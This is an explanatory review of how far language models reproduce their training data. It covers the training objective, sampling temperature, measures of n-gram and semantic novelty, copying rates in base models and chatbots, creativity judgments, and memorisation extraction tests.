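# How far next-token prediction models reproduce the patterns in their training data

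## How next-token prediction works and what counts as reproducing a pattern

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train one on an enormous collection of existing writing, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it gives a higher probability to whatever comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini start out this way. Every target in this training is text that a person or another program has already produced, so people ask how much of what the models write repeats existing sentences, ideas, or habits such as a stock metaphor or a default programming library. To measure this, we can work out from the training procedure what a model would write if training succeeded completely, and compare its actual writing with that.

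### The training objective

Models process text as tokens, each usually a word or part of one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which a model can receive as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. Developers fix the vocabulary, the list of possible tokens, before training. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six open models, the smallest with a vocabulary of 64,256 tokens and the others with 250,624 each. The same text breaks into more tokens with the smaller vocabulary.

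At each position the model takes in the tokens so far and puts out a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The cross-entropy loss scores those probabilities against the token that actually came next:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\Big[-\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})\Big]$$

Here $y$ is a text from the training distribution $p$, $y_i$ is its $i$-th token, $y_{<i}$ is everything before that token, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model with weights $\theta$ assigns. With natural logarithms, a token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it probability 0.01. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the average loss.

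Suppose that some passage has three possible continuations, with shares of 70, 20 and 10% in the data, and that the model gives them probabilities $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$. The average loss at that point is

$$-(0.7\log q_1 + 0.2\log q_2 + 0.1\log q_3)$$

This quantity is the sum of two parts. One is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the continuation is and which no model can change. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between the model's probabilities and the data's and is zero only when the two agree exactly. The model therefore gets its lowest loss, 0.80, by matching the data's probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Exaggerating the probability of the most common continuation increases the loss. Probabilities of 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 give a loss of 0.99, and putting all the probability on the most common continuation gives an infinite loss,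 because the other two do occur.

Trauger and Tewari (2025) work out the general case in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*. If training brings the cross-entropy to its minimum, the model has the true next-token distribution, and sampling from it one token at a time produces whole texts with their true probabilities.

The "true" frequency of a continuation can mean its frequency in the training corpus or in the wider distribution behind the corpus. Almost any passage of more than a few dozen tokens occurs only once in a corpus, so its continuation has a frequency of 100% there. A model that fully minimised the loss on the corpus would reproduce randomly chosen training documents word for word. Kalai and colleagues discuss such a model. It makes no errors if the documents contain none, but it fails at the actual task, which is to approximate the wider distribution, including texts that nobody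 has written yet. Matching that distribution exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data, so real models generalise from similar contexts. How well they do so is an empirical question.

Calibration is one line of evidence. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and treated the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran over 650 such evaluations on trivia and mathematics. The confidence of base models, which have had only next-token training, nearly always tracked their accuracy when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step on mathematics.

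The loss may explain why some models are well calibrated. If the answers a model gave 70% probability were right only 60% of the time, moving some probability away from them would lower the loss, and training tends to make such easy improvements. This supports the idea that models match the frequencies in their training data, but doesn't establish it, because calibration is a weaker property. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that spread its probability evenly over all possible texts would pass their version of the calibration test.

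Base models drift from the ideal over long outputs. During training, a model predicts each token from real text, but in use it relies on its own earlier output, so small errors build on one another. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found that the unpredictability of each step rises as base models generate more text, while that of human text stays steady. The problem hardly shrank on prose between models of 0.5 billion and about 70 billion parameters, but it shrank moderately on code. The usual remedy is to suppress unlikely tokens when sampling, which makes the text better but less varied.

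### Temperature

The commonest tool for this is temperature, a setting that reshapes the model's probabilities before each draw. In the form that *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives, each probability goes to the power $1/T$, and dividing by the total makes the results sum to one again:

$$q_T(x) = \frac{q(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_{x'} q(x')^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the shares unchanged. At 0.5 the exponent is 2, so shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum of 0.54 gives about 91, 7 and 2%. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so that token's share becomes 100%.

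| Sampling rule | Commonest | Second | Third | Chance that two draws match | Loss against the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 52% | 28% | 20% | 39% | 0.87 |
| Temperature 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 54% | 0.80 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 91% | 7% | 2% | 83% | 0.99 |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | infinite |

The fifth column falls as the temperature rises, and *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) includes a short proof that this holds in general. The effect also compounds over the course of a text. With ten independent choices like this one, the probability of choosing the most common option every time is about 3% at temperature 1 and about 38% at temperature 0.5.

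A model that has perfectly learned the frequencies in its data can therefore either reproduce or exaggerate them. When a chatbot always gives the same answer, its training data may well contain many examples of other answers.

### From base model to assistant

The long first stage, pre-training, uses the objective above and accounts for most of the computation. It produces a base model, which continues text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model treats an instruction as text to continue, so it may continue a request for a poem with three more requests, as if the first came from a list of exercises.

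Comparing a base model with its training data is no longer the same as comparing it with human writing, because the data now include text generated by other programs and material chosen to prepare the model for later training. The K2 Team trained its models on up to 22 trillion tokens, and its pre-training data include roughly 10 trillion that other programs generated. It then continued with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens chosen more carefully, a stage that developers call mid-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into its models' mid-training data to prepare them for the later stages.

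Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. There are far fewer examples than pre-training texts, but *Controllable AI* (2026) points out that the loss is the same. The model therefore still learns to match frequencies, now those of the examples.

Preference tuning uses judgments of which of two answers is better to adjust a language model. In the older method, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict these judgments, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

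In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own outputs, and training raises the probability of those that earn a high reward, such as programs that pass their tests. The training objective is the expected reward $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[R(x)]$, which has no term for how often a pattern occurs in the training data.

The order of the training stages varies. Ettinger and colleagues used fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning, while the K2 Team started with reinforcement learning for its largest model and finished with fine-tuning.

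The change of objective matters when judging how well a model reproduces patterns. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one small model, Mistral-7B. The base and fine-tuned versions were fairly well calibrated, but the version further trained with DPO, a form of preference tuning, was clearly not, as one would expect if preference tuning sharpens a distribution. Fine-tuning also has an effect. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) report in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that answers are already much alike after that stage.

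### Four senses of "reproducing a pattern"

In the most literal sense, a model reproduces a pattern when it repeats sequences of words from its training text. To test for this, researchers search the training text for the output's n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. The number of matches means little by itself, because people also write phrases like "at the end of the day" without copying anyone. It has to be compared with the number from the same search on new human writing of the same kind.

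A model can also match frequencies without repeating a sentence. If three stock metaphors appear in the training data in the proportions 70, 20 and 10, a model that uses them in the same proportions has reproduced that pattern exactly, even if it words them differently each time. Checking this requires sampling many answers to the same prompt, sorting them by metaphor, and counting the same metaphors in the training data, which outsiders cannot see for most commercial models.

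A model that produces the most common option more often than it appears in the training data fails to reproduce that data, though critics often describe this as parroting. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) defines it as a shift from the distribution of the human-written source to that of the model's output on the same task. To measure the shift, researchers pick an attribute, such as the sentiment of a book review or the algorithm in a program, and compare how much it varies in each. They usually cannot access the source distribution, so they use a sample of likely training data instead.

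Other studies use people as the baseline. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared answers from models and survey respondents on a scale from 1 to 6, using the effective number of categories, which is the number of equally common categories that would have the same entropy. In the running example, this number is 2.2 at temperature 1 and 1.4 at temperature 0.5. In the study, it was 2.79 for the models and 4.94 for people in the United States. The models' answers were less varied than the respondents', but a survey cannot show whether they were also less varied than the text the models learned from.

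The last sense is convergence with other models. It can occur without exaggeration, since two models that both matched the example perfectly would still agree 54% of the time. Two models could also settle on different options, which would make each monotonous but unlike the other. In the emotion study, the models' answers correlated at 0.72 with one another and at 0.47 with people's, so the models shared something that the respondents did not. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with stories that people had written on a Reddit forum, and found the models' stories consistently more alike.

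A dispute over one prominent result shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues reported an "Artificial Hivemind" among language models, partly because answers to the same prompt scored high on embedding similarity, a measure of closeness in meaning calculated from numerical vectors. They compared these answers with answers to unrelated prompts, which score near zero. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that "homogeneity is a comparative property" and that this comparison is too easy. They found that pairs of answers to the same prompt typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, and that 20 to 32% of these pairs passed the 0.8 threshold that was supposed to indicate convergence.

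Much of the similarity comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, because the original same-prompt pairs passed the threshold two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs. Nobody collected people's answers to these prompts, so how people would have scored is unknown.

### When sameness is wanted

Suppose the three continuations are answers to a factual question and the most common one is correct. A model that matches their frequencies will be wrong three times in ten. Exaggerating the pattern, so that the model always gives the most common answer, removes those errors. But if the most common answer is a popular misconception, the same exaggeration makes the model wrong every time instead of often.

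In Trauger and Tewari's mathematical version of this, no sampling rule is best both for producing the correct sequence and for sampling human language as it is. Any chance of drawing a worse sequence counts as a loss under the first goal, while a rule that always gives the same output fails completely at the second.

Which differences between answers matter depends on the task. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort requests into eight types according to what would count as a meaningful difference between two answers. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one correct answer, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has several. Answers to a mathematics problem can use different methods to reach the same result, and stories should vary in plot, setting or genre as well as in wording. When asked to imagine rolling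 a die, a model should give each number a sixth of the time rather than match how often each appears in the training data.

The distinctions also affect measurement. In a small study with 22 annotators, automatic judges given the relevant definition of difference agreed with people more closely than embedding similarity did.

Models should be consistent about safety, as they should about facts. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) observes that a model that refuses to help with a weapon should still refuse when the request is paraphrased, translated or framed as role-play. A company also has a compliance problem if its chatbot answers the same customer question in two different ways. The wording of code may vary as long as every version does the same thing, though a team maintaining a large program will usually want less variation than that. Brainstorming and fiction need variety,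 because a tenth suggestion is useful only if it differs from the first nine. On contested questions of politics or values, a model that always gives the majority's view leaves everyone else out.

Many real requests mix these demands. Dhingra gives the example of a person who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The answer should never vary on drug interactions or dangerous doses, but it should still lay out a range of treatments.

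## Measuring how much of the output repeats existing text

Exact repetition is the easiest kind of reproduction to check by machine. A program looks up the output's n-grams in a large body of existing text, and the share it cannot find is the output's n-gram novelty. Researchers have to decide how long a match must be before it counts, which text to search, and what human writing should score on the same test. Published figures differ a good deal because of these choices.

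### The calculation

*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) illustrates the method with a twelve-character corpus, hello\$world\$. Each character is a token, and each dollar sign marks the end of a document. Suppose a model writes "lloyd".

| Length n | n-grams in "lloyd" | Not in the corpus | n-gram novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l, l, o, y, d | y | 1 of 5 (20%) |
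| 2 | ll, lo, oy, yd | oy, yd | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| 3 | llo, loy, oyd | loy, oyd | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| 4 | lloy, loyd | lloy, loyd | 2 of 2 (100%) |

Novelty rises with n, because any run that contains something new is itself new. A novelty figure therefore means nothing unless n comes with it, and researchers usually plot the whole curve. They also report how long the matches are. At each letter of "lloyd", the longest run that ends there and occurs in the corpus has 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1 letters, which gives an average of 1.4 and a maximum of 3. (The paper's formal definition and one of its captions have the direction backwards. The example and the results count the n-grams that the corpus lacks.)

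### Searching trillions of tokens

An answer of 450 tokens contains about 100,000 runs of consecutive tokens, and no program can read through trillions of tokens for each one, so search tools index the corpus in advance. A suffix array lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there, which puts all occurrences of a phrase side by side. In a toy corpus, for example, "lloyd" would fall between "llo\$world\$" and "lo\$world\$". One of these two neighbours must share the longest opening with "lloyd", and in this case it is "llo\$world\$", which shares three letters. A single lookup therefore finds the longest match from a given starting point in the answer.

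The search engine infini-gram works this way. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses it to show people who chat with the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models where parts of an answer occur in the training data. The tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data, in about 4.5 seconds per answer. It ignores any match that lies inside a longer one. Nearly everything in an ordinary answer matches something, so it then drops most of the remaining matches. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of output. This favours long matches with unusual words.

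Merrill and colleagues' tool, Rusty-DAWG, stores the corpus as a graph in which repeated passages share a path. Its search time does not grow with the size of the corpus, but it needs about four times as much storage as a suffix array.

When researchers have to search a sample of the web in place of the training data, a match shows that the text existed but not that the model learned from it. Even a match in the real training data does not show which document the model learned the text from. When an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, OLMoTrace matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction, but the model could have learned the line from other pages. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as the cause of an output.

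### How long a match must be

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, searched OLMo 3's training data for 2,000 everyday English sentences from a collection that volunteers write for language learners and translators. They found 826 of them word for word. Some may be there because web crawls picked up the collection itself. But even the sentences that did not occur in full shared a run of about seven tokens with the training data on average.

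Short matches are weak evidence of copying, so *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) counts only matches of at least five words. It measures coverage, the share of a text's words that lie inside at least one such match. Coverage is easier to interpret than n-gram novelty when copying comes in blocks. For example, a 1,000-word text whose only match is a copied 100-word passage has a coverage of 10%.

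Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often prediction alone produces a match. They gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages, some from its training data and some from articles that appeared too late to be in it. The model produced the next ten tokens exactly in 7.5% of the training passages and 1.8% of the new ones, so about a quarter of the apparent copying was text that a good model could guess. Barmina and colleagues cite the corresponding rates for 50 tokens, 0.74% and 0.02%, and use 50 tokens as their own threshold.

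Fifty tokens of English are 150 to 200 characters, or roughly two lines of print. A threshold that high excludes nearly all coincidental matches, but it also misses a distinctive fifteen-word sentence that a model has copied in full.

### The prompt and the human baseline

When a user quotes text from the web and the model repeats it, the output will match the web. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) correct for this by subtracting from each match the longest stretch it shares with the prompt.

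*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes a similar check on AI-written research papers. The models had received the title and abstract of a real paper, so the comparison with that paper excludes every n-gram from the abstract. The check also measures overlap with an unrelated paper from the same collection, to show how much two papers in one field share by chance. The AI-written papers did not reproduce the originals, and the longest shared runs were things like entries in the reference list. One model still scored slightly high, probably because the PDF of the original broke lines and hyphenated words differently, so the filter missed parts of the abstract.

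Human baselines are also easy to get wrong. Merrill and colleagues first compared models with documents held back from the training set of the Pile, a public corpus of 334 billion tokens. A quarter of those documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training set, and 2.4% appeared there in full, so they switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was collected.

Aerni and colleagues used film reviews posted after the models' training cut-offs and found that people had copied some of them. Of 135 reviews with at least 80% of their text already online, 101 repeated older reviews on the same site and 21 copied text from other sites. The average overlap for human reviews was over 7%, but the median was zero.

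### Early results on base models

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, drew the first full novelty curves, which show the share of word sequences of each length that are new. Their tests, called RAVEN, covered OpenAI's GPT-2 and three smaller models trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia. Each model continued documents that were not in its training set, and the real continuations served as the human baseline. In the Wikipedia models' text, 2 to 3% of word pairs were new, compared with 6% in the human text. For three-word sequences, the figures were 17 to 22% and 31%. For sequences of more than six words, a larger share was new in the models' text than in the human text.

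Some outputs contained far more copied text than average. GPT-2 occasionally repeated training passages of more than 1,000 words. All three Wikipedia models produced the same 100-word passage about the Boat Race, an annual rowing competition. The passage occurs 56 times in the training data because the articles on different years share many sentences.

McCoy and colleagues parsed the generated sentences and found that 74% of those from one model had a grammatical structure that no training sentence had, so that model was doing more than filling in templates.

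Three years later, Merrill and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale with Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile, and found the opposite of RAVEN's results for both long and short runs of tokens. Without a prompt, the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, wrote text in which 93% of 10-token runs were new, compared with 98% in the recent human text. Among pairs of tokens, 8% of the model's were new, compared with 5% in the human text.

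Merrill and colleagues suggest that the scale of the models and data may explain the difference, but the methods also differed. McCoy and colleagues let their models choose only among the 40 most likely words at each step, while Merrill and colleagues' main result comes from unrestricted sampling. Merrill and colleagues found that such restrictions make text less novel, especially in short runs. And RAVEN's human baseline came from the same collections as the training data. If those documents repeat one another, as the Boat Race articles do, long runs in the human text will look less novel than those in fresh writing.

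Merrill and colleagues rejected the held-back Pile documents as a baseline, but these documents can still show whether a model repeats its training data more than the data repeat themselves. The average match was 29.9 tokens long in the held-back documents, 6.2 in the largest model's text and 4.7 in the recent human text. The model's text therefore repeated more than new human writing did, but far less than a typical sample of the Pile, which is full of duplicates. A model that matched the frequencies in its training data would have repeated more.

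The average match grew from 4.2 tokens in the smallest Pythia model to 6.2 in the largest. The smallest model scored as more original than people, but weak models get high scores by writing odd sequences of words that nobody else has written. Merrill and colleagues give the example "n-gram n-gram n-gram n-gram", which does not appear in a corpus of three trillion tokens and so counts as novel.

The sampling method had a stronger effect than model size. The share of new 10-token sequences fell from 93% to 71% at temperature 0.5, and to 69% with greedy decoding. Beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and picks the most likely overall, produced the least novel text. With eight candidates, one generated document contained 408 consecutive tokens from the training data. In RAVEN too, every setting that made text more novel also made it worse, at least as measured by how well another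 model could predict it.

These results fit the account of training in the previous section. The largest Pythia model gave higher probabilities to tokens that completed a run found in the training data, and higher still when the run was common there. Sampling rules that favour likely tokens therefore make such runs more frequent in the output. The longest runs included pieces of the Apache software licence, one of which is 64 tokens long and occurs 45,000 times in the Pile.

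### Chatbots answering ordinary requests

Those experiments used base models, mostly without instructions. Aerni and colleagues studied how much chatbots copy in everyday writing tasks. They gave 3,696 prompts to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that were current in 2024. The prompts covered 15 tasks, such as short stories, film reviews, tutorials and recommendation letters. None of the developers had published its training data, so the researchers searched for matches in ten terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022. They counted the output characters that were part of an exact match of at least 50 characters.

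By this measure, the share of the models' text that already existed online ranged from 7% for Gemini to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Rates were similar in two public collections of real conversations with older chatbots. The median for human-written stories, explanations and reviews was zero.

These figures are not direct measures of copying. The web sample omits anything newer or private that the models learned from, so the true overlap with their training data is higher. But 50 characters is only eight to ten words, and many of the matches were stock phrases such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Others were distinctive enough to appear on only a handful of web pages. Aerni and colleagues see no clear boundary between these two kinds of match. A filter may also have lowered Gemini's figure, because its interface sometimes returned an error when it detected recitation.

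The researchers asked models for news articles about real events, some from before the models' training cut-offs and some from after. Overlap with existing text was almost twice as high for the earlier events. Both groups of articles had the same news style, so much of the difference probably came from training text about those particular events. This comparison therefore separates memorized text from common phrasing better than the overall overlap rate does.

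The task mattered even more. Explanatory writing overlapped with the web three to ten times as much as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles averaged over 27%. Half of the stories written to prompts from a Reddit forum had no match of 50 characters. Writers have less freedom with facts than with fiction, and many explanations include standard commands or definitions. A chatbot's figure therefore depends on what people ask it to write.

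Long matches were rare. About 2.5% of the texts contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code in a tutorial on setting up a web server, and Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of Wikipedia's article on black holes. Six of the nine longest matches examined, one per model, contained code, though none of the tasks was a programming task.

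Telling the models not to reproduce existing text lowered the average overlap, from about 16% to 6% for Meta's Llama models and by at least three percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. Rare long matches remained, and some answers still contained 600 to 700 copied characters. Changing the temperature made almost no difference, unlike in the Pythia experiments. This may be because post-training had already concentrated the chatbots' probabilities on a few tokens, so lowering the temperature would change little.

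### How the prompt changes the rate

Barmina and colleagues were able to search the complete training data of the models that they tested, and they varied the prompt systematically. Their framework, PropMe, separates what a model can reproduce when someone tries to make it do so from what it reproduces when nobody is trying. They used five settings:

- no prompt, only the marker that begins a document
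- one common word, such as "The"
- an everyday sentence
- a sentence from a source that the model had not seen, but close in subject and style to its training data
- the first 50 tokens of a document from the training data

The last setting is a standard way of extracting memorised text. For the two sentence settings, the researchers removed any sentence that appeared in the training data, so that no prompt could be an accidental extraction attempt.

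The experiment covered three base models. Comma, with 7 billion parameters, was trained on the Common Pile, a corpus of openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma trained further on a mix of two-thirds Dynaword, a Danish corpus, and one-third Common Pile. OLMo 3, with 32 billion parameters, was trained on about six trillion tokens of Dolma 3, which is mostly web text. The index of Dolma 3 alone took up 52 terabytes. Each model generated 10,000 texts of up to 256 tokens in every setting, at temperature 0.7. The table gives the percentage of texts that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the corpus, excluding loops such as "I'm sorry" repeated many times.

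| Model and corpus searched | No prompt | One word | Everyday sentence | Sentence close to the data | Opening of a training document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 17.7 | 10.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 13.6 |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 1.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 11.4 |
| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | 11.0 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 10.1 |
| OLMo 3, Dolma 3 | 41.4 | 8.6 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 9.0 |

Prompts made of ordinary sentences led to copying in fewer than one text in a hundred. Sentences closer to the training data led to two to seven times as much copying, but still far less than the openings of real training documents did. With no prompt, three of the four rates were higher than those from the openings. The exception was DFM Decoder, which mostly writes Danish without a prompt and so has little chance of matching an English corpus.

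To put both kinds of result on one scale, Barmina and colleagues divide the rate in an ordinary setting by the sum of that rate and the rate in the extraction setting:

$$PM = \frac{f_{\text{ordinary}}}{f_{\text{ordinary}} + f_{\text{extraction}}}$$

A score of 0.5 means the model copies equally often in both settings. For OLMo 3, the score is 41.4 / (41.4 + 9.0), or 0.82, without a prompt and 0.08 with everyday sentences. The score does not show how much the model copies, since rates of 1% in both settings give the same 0.5 as rates of 40% in both. The researchers therefore always report the rates with the score.

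The researchers inspected 100 matched texts that OLMo 3 generated without a prompt, and 72 were coding exercises or other code. About half of Comma's were software licences and code. DFM Decoder reproduced formulaic notices of sales and auctions from Danish newspapers of the 18th and 19th centuries. Models given an academic sentence sometimes went on to produce the open-access notice found in published articles, and everyday sentences occasionally led to passages from the Bible.

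A model that had learned the frequencies in its training data would do roughly this. Without a prompt, it has to start a document from scratch, and many documents in the corpus start with the same licence or template. Prompting it with an everyday sentence rules out most of those openings. Without the same measurement on fresh documents from Dolma 3, we can't tell from the 41.4% whether OLMo 3 produces too much boilerplate or just as much as its training data contain.

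Duplication explains part of the copying. The first 50 tokens of a long match typically occurred many times in the training data, with medians of 10 to 149 occurrences in the Common Pile and 18 to 71 in Dolma 3, depending on the setting. But Comma also reproduced passages whose opening occurred only once. It did so in 6.6% of texts without a prompt and 5.1% of texts that continued a training document. Removing everything that looked like code cut OLMo 3's rate without a prompt from 41.4% to 8.7%, still above the 6.3% for continued documents.

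In the extraction setting, the models reproduced the true next 50 tokens of the document they were continuing in only 1.0 to 2.2% of cases, so most of the long matches came from other documents. Comparing an output only with the document being extracted, as studies of memorised books usually do, misses this kind of copying.

The measured rate also depends on the number of attempts. When the researchers counted prompts instead of generated texts, 3.3 to 7.2% of the everyday sentences used as prompts led to a long match in at least one of ten attempts. A service that answers millions of requests will therefore produce some copied text even if the rate per answer is low.

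Because all three are base models, these rates may not apply to chatbots. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) examined an assistant-style use. It had OLMo 2 32B reason about moral questions in several languages, then used OLMoTrace to search the training data for sources of the model's text. Little of the text was copied in any language. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. But a decision is only a few words long, so it has few tokens that could match, and a verdict in standard wording would not show up as copying even if the model had taken its view of the case entirely from the training data.

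### Paraphrases and renamed variables

Changing one word in every ten is enough to defeat a search for long exact matches. Renaming variables can have the same effect in code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code altered in this way. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. It did worse on snippets longer than 15 tokens, falling far behind a competing method, because each new name split the match into short pieces that many programs share, and the true source no longer ranked first among the results.

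Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, search for meaning instead of wording. They define the novelty of an output $y$ as its distance from the closest passage $d$ in the training corpus $\mathcal{C}$:

$$\min_{d \in \mathcal{C}} \big(1 - \cos(\phi(y), \phi(d))\big)$$

The cosine is the embedding similarity of the two texts, which is close to 1 when their vectors $\phi(y)$ and $\phi(d)$ point in nearly the same direction. In practice, the researchers retrieve the 100 most similar passages from the whole corpus and then use a more precise model to compare them with the output in pieces of 50 to 500 tokens. They divide the similarity by the median for human text outside the corpus. A score of 1 means that the output is as close to the training data as the median human text is, and a higher score means that it is closer.

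They tested SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data. When the models continued a human document, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 slightly more. Without a prompt, both families produced text closer to their training data, which agrees with the exact-match results for Comma and OLMo 3. The larger SmolLM2 models produced less novel text than the smaller ones, as with Pythia. The post-trained versions produced more novel text than the base models, though none of the models had more than 1.7 billion parameters.

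The measure picks up paraphrases, but it does not distinguish new ideas from mistakes. Davydov and colleagues therefore count only correct answers in their tests on mathematics and factual questions, though one of their examples suggests that some wrong answers are still counted. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, the base model answered that it is not harmful and scored 4.88, very close to the training data. The post-trained model answered that gum can block the digestive system and scored 0.51. The paper treats both answers as correct, but the reference answer is that gum passes through. In this case at least, some of the extra novelty comes from departing from the right answer.

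Similarity also depends on the subject. A text on a popular topic has many near neighbours in the corpus even if its author wrote every sentence independently. The "Artificial Hivemind" comparison had the same problem. Dividing a text's score by the score of human text on the same subject helps. But when a model generates text without a prompt, the subject isn't controlled, and the human text used for comparison, from Reddit and scientific papers, may be about something else.

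### New wording and creative writing

Some researchers measure creativity by n-gram novelty. The Creativity Index, for example, scores a text largely by how little of it occurs on the web. Psychologists usually require a creative work to be appropriate as well as new, but word matching tests only for newness. McCoy and colleagues also distinguish novelty from diversity, since a model that repeated one new sentence forever would be novel but not diverse.

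In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the link between novelty and creativity with 26 professional writers. The writers read 50 passages of fiction from the *New Yorker* and 50 passages on the same content by two OLMo models, without knowing how novel each phrase was by the corpus measure. They judged whether individual expressions made sense on their own, fitted the context and struck them as original. An expression counted as creative if it met all three conditions. The writers made 8,618 judgments, including those in a small follow-up with newer models.

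The researchers scored the same expressions by how surprising each word was, given the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the OLMo training data. An increase of one standard deviation in this score roughly doubled the odds that the writers judged an expression creative. Still, they judged only about 9% of the top-scoring quarter creative. They found only about 7% of all the preselected expressions original, so even with a perfect measure, most of the top quarter would not have been judged creative.

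An n-gram search can also miss creative writing, and this error is harder to excuse. About a quarter of the creative expressions were less novel than average. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which uses common words in a common order. It works because of what comes before it in the story, which the search doesn't take into account.

In the OLMo passages, surprising expressions also fitted their context less well than ordinary ones, and the effect was stronger in the newer and larger of the two models. The human passages showed no such difference. The writers objected, for instance, to OLMo 2's "each word spoken a thread in the slow weaving of trust", which one of them said mixed its metaphors. A model's departures from familiar wording seem more likely to be accidental than a good author's.

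The odds of being judged creative were 50% to 60% as high for expressions from the two OLMo models as for human expressions. The figure was also about 50% for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, but only five passages came from each, and both models are now well behind the best available. Most human writing would presumably also fall short of the *New Yorker* fiction used for comparison.

Saakyan and colleagues then asked whether language models could replace the writers as judges. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of the writers' choices that a model finds with the share of the model's choices that match the writers'. Given a few examples, GPT-5 scored 41 out of 100 at picking out original expressions, compared with 10 for random selection. It scored about 14 at picking out expressions that did not fit their context, compared with 2 for random selection.

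## Testing which training texts a model has memorised

Searching a model's output finds only the copying in that output. To learn what else the model could reproduce, researchers pick a text from the training data and try to get the model to produce it, which they call extraction. If they succeed in a way that good guessing can't explain, the weights must hold information about that particular text, and the model has memorised it.

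### Completing a known passage

The standard test prompts the model with a 50-token prefix from a training text, as in the extraction setting of the previous section. The model passes only if it continues with exactly the next 50 tokens, the suffix. It decodes greedily, so each passage gets a yes or no result.

Testing whether greedy decoding reproduces a 50-token suffix can understate or overstate how likely the model is to produce it when sampled. Suppose the model gives 49 of the correct tokens a probability of 0.98 and the remaining one 0.4, while another token at that position has 0.5. Greedy decoding picks the other token and fails every time, but sampling at temperature 1 would produce the whole suffix in about 15% of attempts. If every correct token is instead the most likely one, with a probability of 0.6, greedy decoding always succeeds, but sampling would produce the suffix about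 once in 120 billion attempts.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore use a probabilistic version of the test. They multiply the probabilities that the model gives to the true tokens, each time assuming that everything before was correct:

$$p = \prod_{i=1}^{50} p_\theta(s_i \mid \text{prefix}, s_{<i})$$

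Here $s_i$ is the $i$-th token of the suffix. The researchers run the true passage through the model once and read off the 50 probabilities, so they don't need to sample.

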